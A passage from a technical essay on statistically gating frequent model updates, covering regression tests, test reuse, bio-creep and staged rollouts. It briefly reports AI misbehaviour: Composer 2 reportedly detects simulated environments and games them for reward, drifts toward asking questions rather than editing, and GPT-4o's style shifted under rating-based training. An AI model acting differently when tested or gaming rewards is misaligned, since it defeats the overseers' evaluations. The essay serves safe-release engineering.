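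These calculations assume that the items are independent, but test items often come in groups of near-copies. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for clustered data that widens the confidence bound to allow for this. Allowing for clustering can change the conclusion. *The Frontier Must Grow* tested four series of checkpoints on 889 short programs built from 25 templates. The gain from the last round of training was significant in all four series when every program was counted separately, but when errors were clustered by template, the two-sided intervals for three of the four included zero.

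### How equal averages hide changed answers

A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Both versions scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one version with the other would turn 5.2% of all answers from right to wrong without changing the average score.

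An update can also make a language model fail items it used to pass. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, describe a school maths problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly computed the weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the result of counting five weekday classes in total instead of five a day. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that could predict such flips with little computation, such as the model's confidence or how far its answer probabilities had moved. The best signal varied with the task and the pair of models, so a developer still has to run the test items and check the answers.

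In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured how much of this change exceeds ordinary randomness. He asked two small Llama models the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but this was the net result of much larger changes in both directions. By his measure, 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. Llama 3.1 improved in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics, despite its higher average.

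Some of this churn is noise. In a second pair of models, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the number of questions that got worse was within the range Cacioli got by randomly shuffling the version labels. Asking each question only once adds more noise. For the Llama pair, it missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reasonably stable score.

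Retraining alone produces many flips. When *The Frontier Must Grow* repeated its final round of training on identical data with a different random seed, average accuracy over four series hardly changed. But in one series of 2,340 items, the retrained model gained 87 and lost 57, a difference that would be significant at the 5% level in a sign test, which compares gains with losses. This variation makes it harder to show that a training method works, but it matters less for a gate, which only has to test the particular checkpoint that users will get.

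A developer who cares about negative flips should limit them directly, because a limit on the average allows any number of them as long as gains offset them. The developer also has to specify the denominator. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all items, while Sheng and Lu divide them by the items the old model got right. In the opening example, 50 negative flips would be 5% by the first definition and 6.25% by the second.

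### How many items rule out a one-point loss

The safest calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers can stray from its true value. For paired differences between −1 and 1, a lower bound that fails at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time is

$$L = \bar{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, shrinking the square root to one point takes

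$$n = \frac{2\ln 20}{0.01^2} \approx 60{,}000 \text{ items}.$$

With a one-point margin, the candidate passes only if it scores at least as well as the incumbent on the test, and a candidate that is exactly as good will do so only about half the time. The chance that a harmless candidate passes is called the power of the test. Under a formula from Zhang and colleagues, guaranteeing 80% power requires about 180,000 items.

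Hoeffding's inequality is expensive because it allows for the worst case, in which nearly every answer changes. If a share $c$ of answers changes and there is no true loss, the variance of the paired difference is just $c$. A normal approximation then gives

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,c}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where 0.842 is the allowance for 80% power. With 10% of answers changing and a one-point margin, this is about 6,200 items. The same formula gives the other entries below.

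| Margin | 2% of answers change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 300 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 1,200 | 6,200 | 12,400 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 | 24,700 | 49,500 |

The normal approximation is probably good enough for common failures, but it becomes unreliable when only a few items change, as is typical of rare and serious faults.

The table is fairly encouraging for a fast loop, because one five-hour update should change fewer answers than a jump between major versions, and fewer changes mean a smaller test. This saving is limited, though, because a model that samples its answers at random will give different answers to some items even when its weights have not changed. A loss of one point may also be far too much to allow in one of several updates a day, and halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed.

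A gate with too little test data rejects every update, so the model never changes. Zhang and colleagues tested their gate on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test items per digit and a margin of three points. In one experiment, the proposed updates averaged between 95.4% and 95.7% accuracy, against 94.8% for the current model, and the gate rejected all of them. By Hoeffding's formula, 36 items leave an uncertainty of about 41 points, so no update could have passed.

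### Turning many tests into one decision

An update normally aims to improve one thing without damaging the rest, so a gate needs both kinds of test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, by Subodh Lonkar, combines them in a rule called Evidence-Governed Evolution. The rule is mainly for changes to an agent's prompts, memory and tools, but Lonkar extends it to weights, with extra controls on matters such as where the training data came from. The developer first freezes the candidate and then draws fresh test items. The candidate passes if it meets three requirements:

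- On at least one primary objective $r$, the lower bound on its gain over the incumbent reaches a meaningful improvement: $L_r \ge \delta_r$.
- On every protected capability $r$, the lower bound on its difference from a fixed reference version stays within the permitted loss: $L_r \ge -\varepsilon_r$.
- It passes every mandatory check, such as limits on tool permissions, data access and computing resources, or a required human approval.

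An update that fails a mandatory check is rejected, however well it scores on other tests. Mandatory checks matter most for rare but serious failures, which barely change an average score. A model that deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks loses only 0.01 percentage points of task success, so the developer needs a separate rule against it.

The hypothetical candidate below is clearly better at its main job, but it does not pass.

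| Requirement | Compared with | Observed difference | Lower bound | Bound needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (primary) | Incumbent | +3.0 | +1.4 | +1.0 | Pass |
| Secure code (protected) | Reference version | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.0 | Inconclusive |
| Refusal of harmful requests (protected) | Reference version | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 | Pass |
| Tool permissions within limits (mandatory) | – | – | – | – | Pass |

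The code security test was too small to show whether the candidate is worse. Lonkar records this outcome as inconclusive rather than as a rejection, although the incumbent stays in place either way. From this record, the developer can tell whether to fix the model or plan a larger test. Adding items until the candidate passes would invalidate the result, unless the developer had planned for this in advance.

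When a candidate must pass every protected test, the developer doesn't need a stricter error rate for each added capability. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harmful candidate is accepted only if it passes the test it should fail, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other tests there are. The primary objectives are different because a candidate needs to succeed on only one of them, and each gives it another chance to pass by luck. Lonkar's rule divides its error budget among all the tests.

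Adding more tests makes the check more likely to reject a harmless candidate. If a candidate with no true loss has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it passes all eight only 17% of the time. To keep the overall chance at 80%, each test needs a power of about 97%, which requires roughly twice as many items.

### Checking the grader

For many capabilities, an automated grader, often another language model, assigns the score. Errors that affect both checkpoints equally cancel out in the comparison, but the result is misleading if the grader overrates the candidate more than the other checkpoint. This could happen if the update changed the candidate's style, as training on thumbs-up ratings did to GPT-4o.

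Lonkar's rule corrects for this by comparing the automated grader with a trusted one, such as a program that checks the answer or a panel of people who don't know which model wrote it. On a separate sample, both graders score both checkpoints. Let $w$ be the candidate's advantage according to the automated grader minus its advantage according to the trusted one. The corrected lower bound is

$$L = (\bar{d} - h_d) - (\bar{w} + h_w),$$

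where $h_d$ and $h_w$ allow for sampling error in the two averages. If the automated grader shows a gain of four points but overrates the candidate by three, only one point remains, before either allowance. The developer has to repeat this for every candidate, as each update may change the grader's bias.

The number of items this calibration requires is a serious weakness. Because $w$ can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, twice the range of an ordinary score difference, Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many items for the same precision. In Lonkar's planning example, testing a candidate whose true result is ten points above the threshold takes about 16,900 evaluation items and 67,700 calibration items. No panel of people could grade that many in a five-hour cycle. By the same formula, using the trusted grader to compare the checkpoints directly would take only about 4,200 items,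 so this form of calibration uses more trusted gradings than it saves. It could still be worthwhile with a statistical bound that accounts for how rarely the two graders disagree.

Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation with made-up score distributions and states that this was not a test on a real agent. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten candidates, and the harmful ones were actually 10 points worse than the incumbent. When the grader overrated candidates by 25 points, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the calibrated gate accepted none. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since the bias turned a 10-point loss into an apparent 15-point gain. In a more informative run, the calibration sample understated the bias, and the calibrated gate accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign. Calibration on unrepresentative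 tasks may therefore give no protection.

### Two working gates

The release gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* adds two checks to the retention and serving limits described earlier, and any check that wasn't run counts as a failure.

| Check | What the candidate must do |
|---|---|
| Improvement | Beat the incumbent in a sign test at the 5% level, counting each family of related tasks once, and solve at least as many tasks |
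| Retention | Lose no more than 5 points on the held-out tests of any earlier release |
| Anchor | Lose no more than 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks |
| Serving | Give the same answers when served as when tested on at least 75% of up to eight tasks |

The improvement check is a statistical superiority test, but the retention and anchor checks only compare the observed loss with a limit. They make no allowance for sampling error, so on a small test set they can reject harmless updates and accept harmful ones. On 40 questions, one net lost answer is a loss of 2.5 percentage points, so the two-point anchor limit allows none. If 10% of answers change at random, a candidate with no true loss fails about 40% of the time, and one with a true loss of 5 points passes about 20% of the time. The software now offers a 200-question set and can count net lost answers instead of using a percentage.

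The main experiments in the paper used a simpler gate, which accepted any candidate with a net gain on 400 programs. It accepted all 24 candidates in the last two series of runs. Nine of their gains were not statistically significant by a stricter standard, which the software recorded but did not enforce. A separate exam later failed to confirm two of the 24 gains.

The exam consisted of programs the original model had failed, so the next model could hardly do worse. Other gates could easily have the same flaw. The first round of training seemed to produce a large gain, but accuracy on a fresh exam rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

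*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), from the company Fastino Labs, describes a system that also relies heavily on past failures. A large language model diagnoses a small deployed model's mistakes, builds training data to correct them and retrains the small model. The retrained model must normally fix at least 96% of the old failures and may get at most two previously correct answers wrong. The same two-error limit applies to the test set from the previous checkpoint.

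In one trial, a small classifier sorted 2,999 requests from the public dataset CLINC150 by what the user wanted, and got 453 wrong. The retrained model corrected 450 of these and got one of 198 previously correct answers wrong. The agent then added 17 training examples aimed at the remaining errors. The second version fixed 98.5% of the old failures, down from 99.3%, a difference of about four requests, so the agent discarded it and kept the first.

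Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise in accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is accuracy on all requests and the second is the share of old failures fixed after training on corrected versions of those same failures. The 198 passing items are better evidence of what users would notice, but the sample is small. One error in 198 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.4%, or around 60 newly broken answers among the 2,546 that had been right.

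The two-error limit is also weaker than it seems, because a candidate that breaks 1% of previously correct answers would pass on 198 items about two times in three. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed count because a percentage would allow more errors on a larger test set. But a fixed count makes a good candidate more likely to fail when the developer tests it on more items.

### What the test suite leaves out

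Careful statistics only help with the behaviours a suite measures. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026. The changes were to prompts and product settings, not weights, but they had to pass the same kind of offline checks.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating users' complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations and removed prompt lines one at a time to measure each one's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. If the drop was three percentage points and 10% of answers changed, about 700 paired items would have been enough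 to rule out such a loss. The original suite probably lacked tasks that could reveal the drop, so adding more of the same tasks would not have helped.

The other two faults got through for different reasons. One was a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. On 26 March, it began clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it affected only stale sessions. The other fault began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to reduce delays. Its own tests had correctly shown that this made the model slightly less capable, but the company accepted too large a loss. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

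Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce capability. Unlike a system prompt, a weight update has no separate lines that a developer can delete, so the developer depends more on the breadth of the evaluations.

One way to choose that breadth is to start from what would hurt users. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies building on someone else's model group their tests by risk. Each group has its own threshold, so a high score in one cannot make up for a failure in another. The paper's example for a coding assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, correctly formatted output every time and no security violations.

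Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each run three to five times. Database and authentication code stayed mostly stable across models, but tasks that required structured output often broke. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in data the prompt had not requested. An overall correctness score could easily have hidden these failures, even though they would break a program that reads the output. The evidence is thin because Chishti and colleagues ran the prompts by hand and set their thresholds by intuition, but it agrees with Cacioli's physics result and with Anthropic's experience. The remedy is to give each group its own margin and enough items to enforce it. Ten groups at 6,200 items each would take 62,000 fresh items per candidate, which gives developers a strong reason to reuse old ones.

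## What happens when the same tests judge hundreds of updates?

Using the same release gate for hundreds of updates can cause two problems that using it once cannot. The test results become less reliable because each one influences later candidates, and small permitted losses in performance add up from one update to the next. A developer who tests an update every five hours makes 144 release decisions in a 30-day month, so either problem could become serious within weeks. Fresh test items prevent the first problem but not the accumulated losses, which only a comparison with an older checkpoint can reveal.

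### How results leak into the next candidate

Teams that write ordinary software rerun the same tests on every version. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* that this is risky in machine learning because later models can overfit the test set, doing well on its particular items without getting better at the task.

This can happen even if no test item ever enters the training data. When several candidates are equally good, the ones that pass are those that happen to suit the test items. The developer trains the next candidate from one of them, and the new candidate inherits some of that chance fit to the test. Engineers also learn from the results. If a change to the reward signal passes, they may push it further, and if it fails, they try something else.

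*PACE* (2026) studies agents that revise their own system prompts. These agents usually accept any change that scores higher than the current version on a small test set, which they reuse every round. Noise alone will make some changes score higher, so the agents keep modifying themselves even when they have found no real improvements.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model, testing each on the same 100 cases. They started with the best possible model, so every change would make it worse. The developer saw only whether each change passed, altered one irrelevant variable at a time, and kept going in the same direction after a pass. Each test had a 10% error rate, but the gate approved at least one worse model in 75% of runs. The simulation measured accuracy by AUC, where guessing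 scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. By the end, the model's AUC appeared from the tests to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

This developer was trying to overfit. A loop like Cursor's trains on users' responses, not test results, so much less information about the tests should leak into the model. The remaining routes are the choice of which checkpoint to train from and the engineers' decisions about what to change.

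### How many items 144 decisions need

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) calculates how large a test set must be to stay reliable over a given number of uses. The paper's system, ease.ml/ci, automatically tests each new model a developer submits.

For a single model, the chance that the accuracy measured on $n$ items exceeds the true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. A developer who accepts a chance $\delta$ of such an error needs $n = -\ln\delta/(2\varepsilon^2)$ items.

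Now suppose the developer submits $H$ models in turn and sees a pass or a fail after each. The second model may depend on the first result, so there are two possible second models. There are four possible third models, and so on. Nobody knows in advance which of them the developer will submit, so the test set has to be accurate for all of them. There are at most $2^H$ possible histories of results, and the chance of an error on any of them is at most the sum of the separate chances:

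$$2^H e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{H\ln 2 - \ln\delta}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $H = 32$, this gives 6,279 items for a tolerance of five points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and 156,955 for a tolerance of one point. A month of five-hour updates needs

$$n = \frac{144 \times 0.693 + 9.21}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 545{,}000.$$

These figures are for comparing one model's accuracy with a fixed threshold. Comparing a candidate with the incumbent takes about four times as many items, because the method estimates two accuracies, each to within half the tolerance. The table shows how the number of items required varies for a one-point tolerance.

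| What the test checks | Does the developer see each result? | 32 decisions | 144 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's accuracy | No | 63,000 | 71,000 |
| Candidate's accuracy | Yes | 157,000 | 545,000 |
| Gain over the incumbent | Yes | 642,000 | 2.2 million |
| Gain over the incumbent, if at most 10% of answers change | Yes | 68,000 | 228,000 |
| Gain over the incumbent, if at most 2% of answers change | Yes | 15,000 | 51,000 |

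The 545,000 items are a worst case. The calculation allows for a developer who uses every result to overfit, and it gives all $2^{144}$ histories equal weight. In practice, most results are predictable, and consecutive candidates give mostly the same answers. The last two rows use a sharper inequality that accounts for this similarity between candidates. If a five-hour update changes only 2% of answers, a test set of 51,000 items could last a month.

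Renggli and colleagues tried this approach on eight models that a team had successively submitted to a competition for classifying emotions in text. Testing the seven updates with a two-point tolerance and hidden results would have required 44,268 items under Hoeffding's inequality. The competition's 5,509 items were enough once the system took into account that no two submissions differed on more than 10% of predictions.

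Feng and colleagues' method saves data in another way. A plain Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate equally among the possible tests. When an update passes, their method reassigns its test's share to later tests. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, most of them real improvements, this raised the average number of approvals from 2 to 4.5. Their best version averaged 5.5, but it requires the developer to specify in advance how the updates will be produced. That is probably easier for an automated loop than for a team of engineers, because the loop repeats much the same procedure each time.

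### What fresh and hidden items change

One way to prevent leaks is to hide the results from the developers. In one mode, ease.ml/ci accepts every submission and emails the real result to someone outside the development team, which reduces the 545,000 items to 71,000. A release gate can't hide whether an update passed, because the developer can see which checkpoint is serving users, but it can withhold the scores and the list of failed items.

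Another mode replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then every result has been a failure, so only one sequence of results is possible, and the test set can be as small as it would be if the results were hidden. This works well when models rarely pass, but in a fast loop where most candidates pass, the developer would need a new test set almost every cycle.

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh items for every candidate, as Lonkar's Evidence-Governed Evolution requires. To keep the same guarantee over a month, each of the 144 sets would need about 71,000 items, or 10 million in total. Reusing one set of 545,000 requires far less labelling, which was the main cost that Renggli and colleagues wanted to reduce. But the developer would have to run every candidate on all 545,000 items, or 78 million runs a month instead of 10 million. For a coding agent, running a task may cost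 more than grading it, since a program can often check the answer. Fresh items could then be cheaper, if the developer can produce enough of them.

A compromise is to replace the test set on a schedule. The ease.ml/ci system counts how often the developer uses each set and signals when a new one is needed, after the set reaches its limit. Engineers can then use the old set for development. With an update every five hours, a set designed for 32 uses would last about a week.

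Live traffic can supply fresh test tasks, but the developer also trains the next candidate on it. The developer therefore has to set test tasks aside before training begins, or use only those that arrive after it ends. Most live tasks also come without a trusted answer, so somebody has to write one or build a program that checks the result.

### Approvals by chance

Fresh items stop leaks, but a candidate can still pass by luck. If 144 candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, a superiority test at the 5% level will pass about seven of them ($144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$), and the chance that it passes none is less than 0.1%. Shipping an equally good model does little harm, but a non-inferiority test at the 5% level will also pass about seven of 144 worse candidates whose true loss equals the margin.

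If the developer knows that there will be 144 tests, a Bonferroni correction reduces the error rate allowed for each to 0.035%. With 10% of answers changing and a one-point margin, a test with 80% power then needs about 17,900 items instead of 6,200. That increase seems manageable with a known number of tests, but a live loop has no planned end, so the developer has no fixed number by which to divide the permitted error. *PACE* adds that such corrections use up the permitted error so quickly that the gate misses real gains.

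*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* avoids the need for a fixed number of tests by giving the $j$-th test a share of the error budget proportional to $1/j^2$. These shares add up to a finite total even if the tests never end. Later tests are stricter, so they need more data. In Lonkar's planning example, the evaluation sample grows from 16,900 items for the first candidate to 31,700 for the tenth and 46,400 for the hundredth. The test count $j$ never restarts, even after a rejection or a rollback.

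Other recent methods replace the usual significance test with an e-value, a nonnegative measure of the evidence against the claim that the candidate is no better. If the claim is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so it will be 20 or more at most 5% of the time. A developer can update the e-value as results arrive and stop at any point without invalidating the test.

*PACE* uses this to limit false acceptances within a single round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also limits them across rounds and reports higher final scores than *PACE*. It notes that many older methods for long series of tests assume the tests are independent, which is hard to guarantee when each candidate depends on earlier feedback. Some e-value methods do not need this assumption. Both papers study changes to prompts and other software around a model, so nobody has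 shown how well the methods work for frequent weight updates.

### How small losses add up

A model can get steadily worse even if every gate decision is correct. Suppose the margin is one point and every update truly loses 0.1 point. Each update falls well within the margin, so approving it is correct by the gate's standard. After 144 updates, though, the model has lost 14.4 points, and if it started out solving 80% of tasks, it now solves 65.6%.

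Sampling error would slow this down slightly. With 6,200 items and 10% of answers changing, a candidate that loses 0.1 point passes about 72% of the time, compared with 80% for a harmless one. About 104 of the 144 candidates would pass, for a total loss of about 10 points. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 point would help, but each test would need about 620,000 items.

Losses add up like this only if something keeps pushing updates in the same direction. If each update were as likely to gain 0.1 point as to lose it, most gains and losses would cancel, and the total change after 144 updates would typically be only about 1.2 points. A flawed reward signal is dangerous because it pushes each update in the same direction. Composer's growing habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits probably built up this way.

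A drug trial may approve a new treatment that is slightly worse than the existing one, and the next trial then uses the new treatment as its standard. Medical statisticians call the gradual decline that can result bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. At the time, the US regulator was considering whether manufacturers could update such software under rules agreed in advance.

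### Approval as a series of tests

Feng, Emerson and Simon treat approval as online hypothesis testing, in which tests arrive one at a time and the gate must decide on each without information from later ones. Each test is an attempt to reject the hypothesis that an update is unacceptable. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. Their measures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. Each test uses only data collected after the manufacturer proposed the update, because the manufacturer may have trained on earlier data.

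The paper compares several policies for approving updates. Blind approves every update, and Fixed always keeps the first model. Reset tests each update against the current model, and Baseline tests it against the first one, both at the 5% significance level. Of these, only Fixed limits the errors that build up over many updates, because it approves no updates.

Two further policies do limit them. Both count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step looks acceptable. The Bad Approval Count is the expected number of bad approvals in a window of the last $W$ steps:

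$$\text{BAC}_W = \mathbb{E}[\text{bad approvals in the window}].$$

This can be too strict for a manufacturer who accepts an occasional setback in return for faster progress. The alternative, Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR), allows more errors when the model is really improving. A benchmark is an approved model that has also passed a superiority test against the previous benchmark. The two ratios are

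$$\frac{\text{bad approvals}}{1 + \text{new benchmarks}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{bad benchmarks}}{1 + \text{new benchmarks}},$$

where a bad benchmark is one that is not really superior to its predecessor. The policy controls a version of each ratio that divides the expected numerator by the expected denominator. The denominators count benchmarks because a manufacturer could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly identical models.

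Both policies control their errors through alpha-investing. The policy starts with an error budget, set at 0.2 in the simulations, and chooses how much of it to use as the permitted error rate for each test. Under BAC, the rates of all the tests in the window can add up to no more than the budget. If the budget is divided evenly over a window of 15 steps, each test gets a little over 1%. The policy recovers that amount when the test leaves the window, and under BABR it also adds to the budget by finding new benchmarks. If the window never ended, BAC would use up its budget without recovering any of it, and eventually almost no update could pass.

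The policies also use gate-keeping, which compares the candidate with the oldest approved model first, then with each later one, and stops at the first failure. As in any gate where a candidate must pass every test, each comparison can use the full error rate allotted to the candidate.

If each step of the loop takes five hours, a 15-step window lasts about three days. A limit of 0.2 bad approvals per window therefore allows about two a month, which might be acceptable for small losses of quality but not for serious safety failures. The comparisons could also take a lot of compute, because after 100 approvals the developer would have to run up to 100 old checkpoints on the new data.

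### What the simulations found

In the simulation designed to cause bio-creep, the manufacturer proposed 200 successive updates. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. The margin was five points. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 steps in all. The table gives the final specificity and sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

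| Policy | Compares each update with | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | – | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Blind | – | No better than guessing | 71.2% / 71.1% |
| Reset | The current model | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | The first model | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| BAC | All approved models | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |
| BABR | All approved models | 78.2% / 77.7% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

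Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost about seven points on each measure. BAC and BABR approved about one and lost about one point or less. This is fairly strong evidence against a gate that compares each candidate only with the incumbent, although the researchers designed the updates to exploit that weakness.

The second simulation shows that comparing only with the first model is not enough either. Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many that lost earlier gains but still passed because the first model was weak. A gate needs both comparisons, one to protect the original abilities and another to protect later gains.

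Stricter policies slow improvement but lose little accuracy in the long run. When the manufacturer simply retrained on more and more data, every policy that allowed updates ended with about 95% or 96% on both measures after 40 steps. Averaged over the whole period, specificity was 92.8% under Blind, 87.9% under Reset and 85.8% under BAC. A strict policy catches up because a later candidate's gain is eventually large enough to detect. The delay therefore matters most when users would benefit from each improvement immediately.

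Feng, Emerson and Simon do not think an automatic policy can guarantee low error rates forever and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. A model that changes several times a day would probably need such reviews far more often.

### Comparing with a fixed reference version

Lonkar's rule needs fewer comparisons than BAC because it tests protected capabilities only against the fixed reference version. If the permitted loss is one point, every approved candidate is at most one point below the reference, however many updates came before it. This holds as long as none of the confidence bounds is wrong, and the error budget limits the chance that any of them is.

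In the example where every update loses 0.1 point, a fixed reference would limit the total loss after 144 candidates to a little over one point instead of about ten, given fresh items and the same test size. The first few candidates would pass fairly easily, but one 0.5 points below the reference would pass only about a third of the time, and one a full point below would pass 5% of the time. The total loss would still slightly exceed the margin because the developer tries so many times, so the test still needs a correction for repeated attempts.

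A reference can't stay fixed forever. As the model learns, more of its answers differ from the reference's, and each comparison needs more data. An old reference also doesn't protect abilities the model gained later, as the Baseline policy showed.

Replacing the reference with the current model could restart the creep, so Lonkar requires a separate test, called a bridge test, of the new reference against the old one. It uses fresh items and draws on the same error budget as the tests of candidates. Suppose the developer has replaced the reference $K$ times, and the $k$-th replacement was allowed to lose at most $\rho_k$. If a candidate $A$ may lose at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the latest reference, its total loss compared with the original reference $A^{(0)}$ is limited by

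$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\left(\varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\right),$$

where $Q$ is the true average score. The proof simply adds up the losses permitted at each step.

If the developer replaces the reference every month, and allows each new reference to be half a point worse than the last and each candidate to be one point worse than the current reference, the total loss after a year is at most $1 + 12 \times 0.5 = 7$ points. That is a lot, but the developer knows the limit in advance and can lower it by replacing the reference less often. Requiring each new reference to be at least as good as the old one would keep the limit at one point, but that test is difficult to pass unless the new reference is clearly better on every protected capability. Bridge tests can at least be large, since a monthly test doesn't have to fit into a five-hour cycle.

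### When users and tasks change

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume a constant population, meaning that the patients, or the users and tasks in a coding product, stay much the same over time. Feng, Emerson and Simon tested what happens when this assumption is false. BAC still controlled its errors when overall performance rose and fell but the ranking of the models stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, the policy approved updates that looked better only for a while. Average specificity was 68.7%, compared with 71.1% if the model had never been updated. The version of the paper published in 2021 suggests tracking the scores of all earlier candidates to check that their ranking is stable.

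*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) assumes only that performance can change by a limited amount over a short period, which is weaker than assuming a constant population. Its method runs several approval policies side by side, from blind approval to strict testing, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. Because the software can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty, the method can guarantee that the average loss stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin.

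Feng tested the method on ten years of intensive-care records, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital and a new version every quarter. The method's average loss was about 0.08, the same as with repeated significance tests, and blind approval did slightly better at 0.075. In a second experiment, predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the error of a model that never changed rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The new method did almost as well as repeated significance tests, the best policy in that experiment.

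This method would be hard to apply directly to a coding agent. It needs correct answers for a sample of cases from every period and a fallback whose loss is known and constant. An older checkpoint is the obvious fallback for a language model, but it can also perform worse as users' tasks change.

An update can change the tasks on which the developer judges it, for example if users start giving a more capable agent harder work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a test that corrects for this shift and keeps the current version when the evidence is unclear. The paper combines established statistical methods but does not prove that the combination is safe when the agent proposes its own changes.

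Lonkar's limit on total loss also depends on a constant set of tasks. A half-point loss on March's tasks and another on June's do not add up to a one-point loss on either set. But a developer who has kept the original reference checkpoint can measure the total loss directly by running it and the current candidate on today's tasks. Even if 20% of answers have changed, ruling out a one-point loss takes about 12,400 items, which seems manageable for a monthly check.

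## What can a trial on a small share of users detect?

A trial on a small share of users can reveal within minutes that a candidate update crashes, stalls or fails at a common task. With hundreds of thousands of interactions, it can also measure modest changes in how users respond. It is a poor way to find harm that is rare, that appears slowly or that users enjoy.

Offline tests can't replace a trial on real users, partly because a model may behave differently when tested. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated coding environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation.

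### Who sees the candidate's answers

| Design | Who gets the candidate's answers | What the developer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Nobody | Errors, speed and graded quality on live requests |
| Canary | A small group, for hours or a day | Crashes, delays and large jumps in complaints |
| A/B test | A random group, often large, for days or weeks | The average effect on what users do |
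| Staged rollout | A growing share of users, and finally everyone | All of these, with more precision at each stage |

In a shadow test, users don't see the candidate's answers, so the developer can't learn whether users would have accepted them. The test also covers only one turn of a conversation, because the user's next message responds to the incumbent's answer. Coding agents are even harder to test this way, because two versions can't both edit the same files. The candidate needs a copy of the project or simulated tools.

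Canaries and A/B tests can share a basic design. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how companies such as Netflix assign users to a canary at random. The two differ mostly in purpose, since teams run a canary to look for a reason to stop and an A/B test to estimate how much a change helps or hurts. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary is too small for subtle measurements but can show a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra delay of 200 milliseconds. Later stages, at 10%, 50% and 100% of traffic, support finer comparisons.

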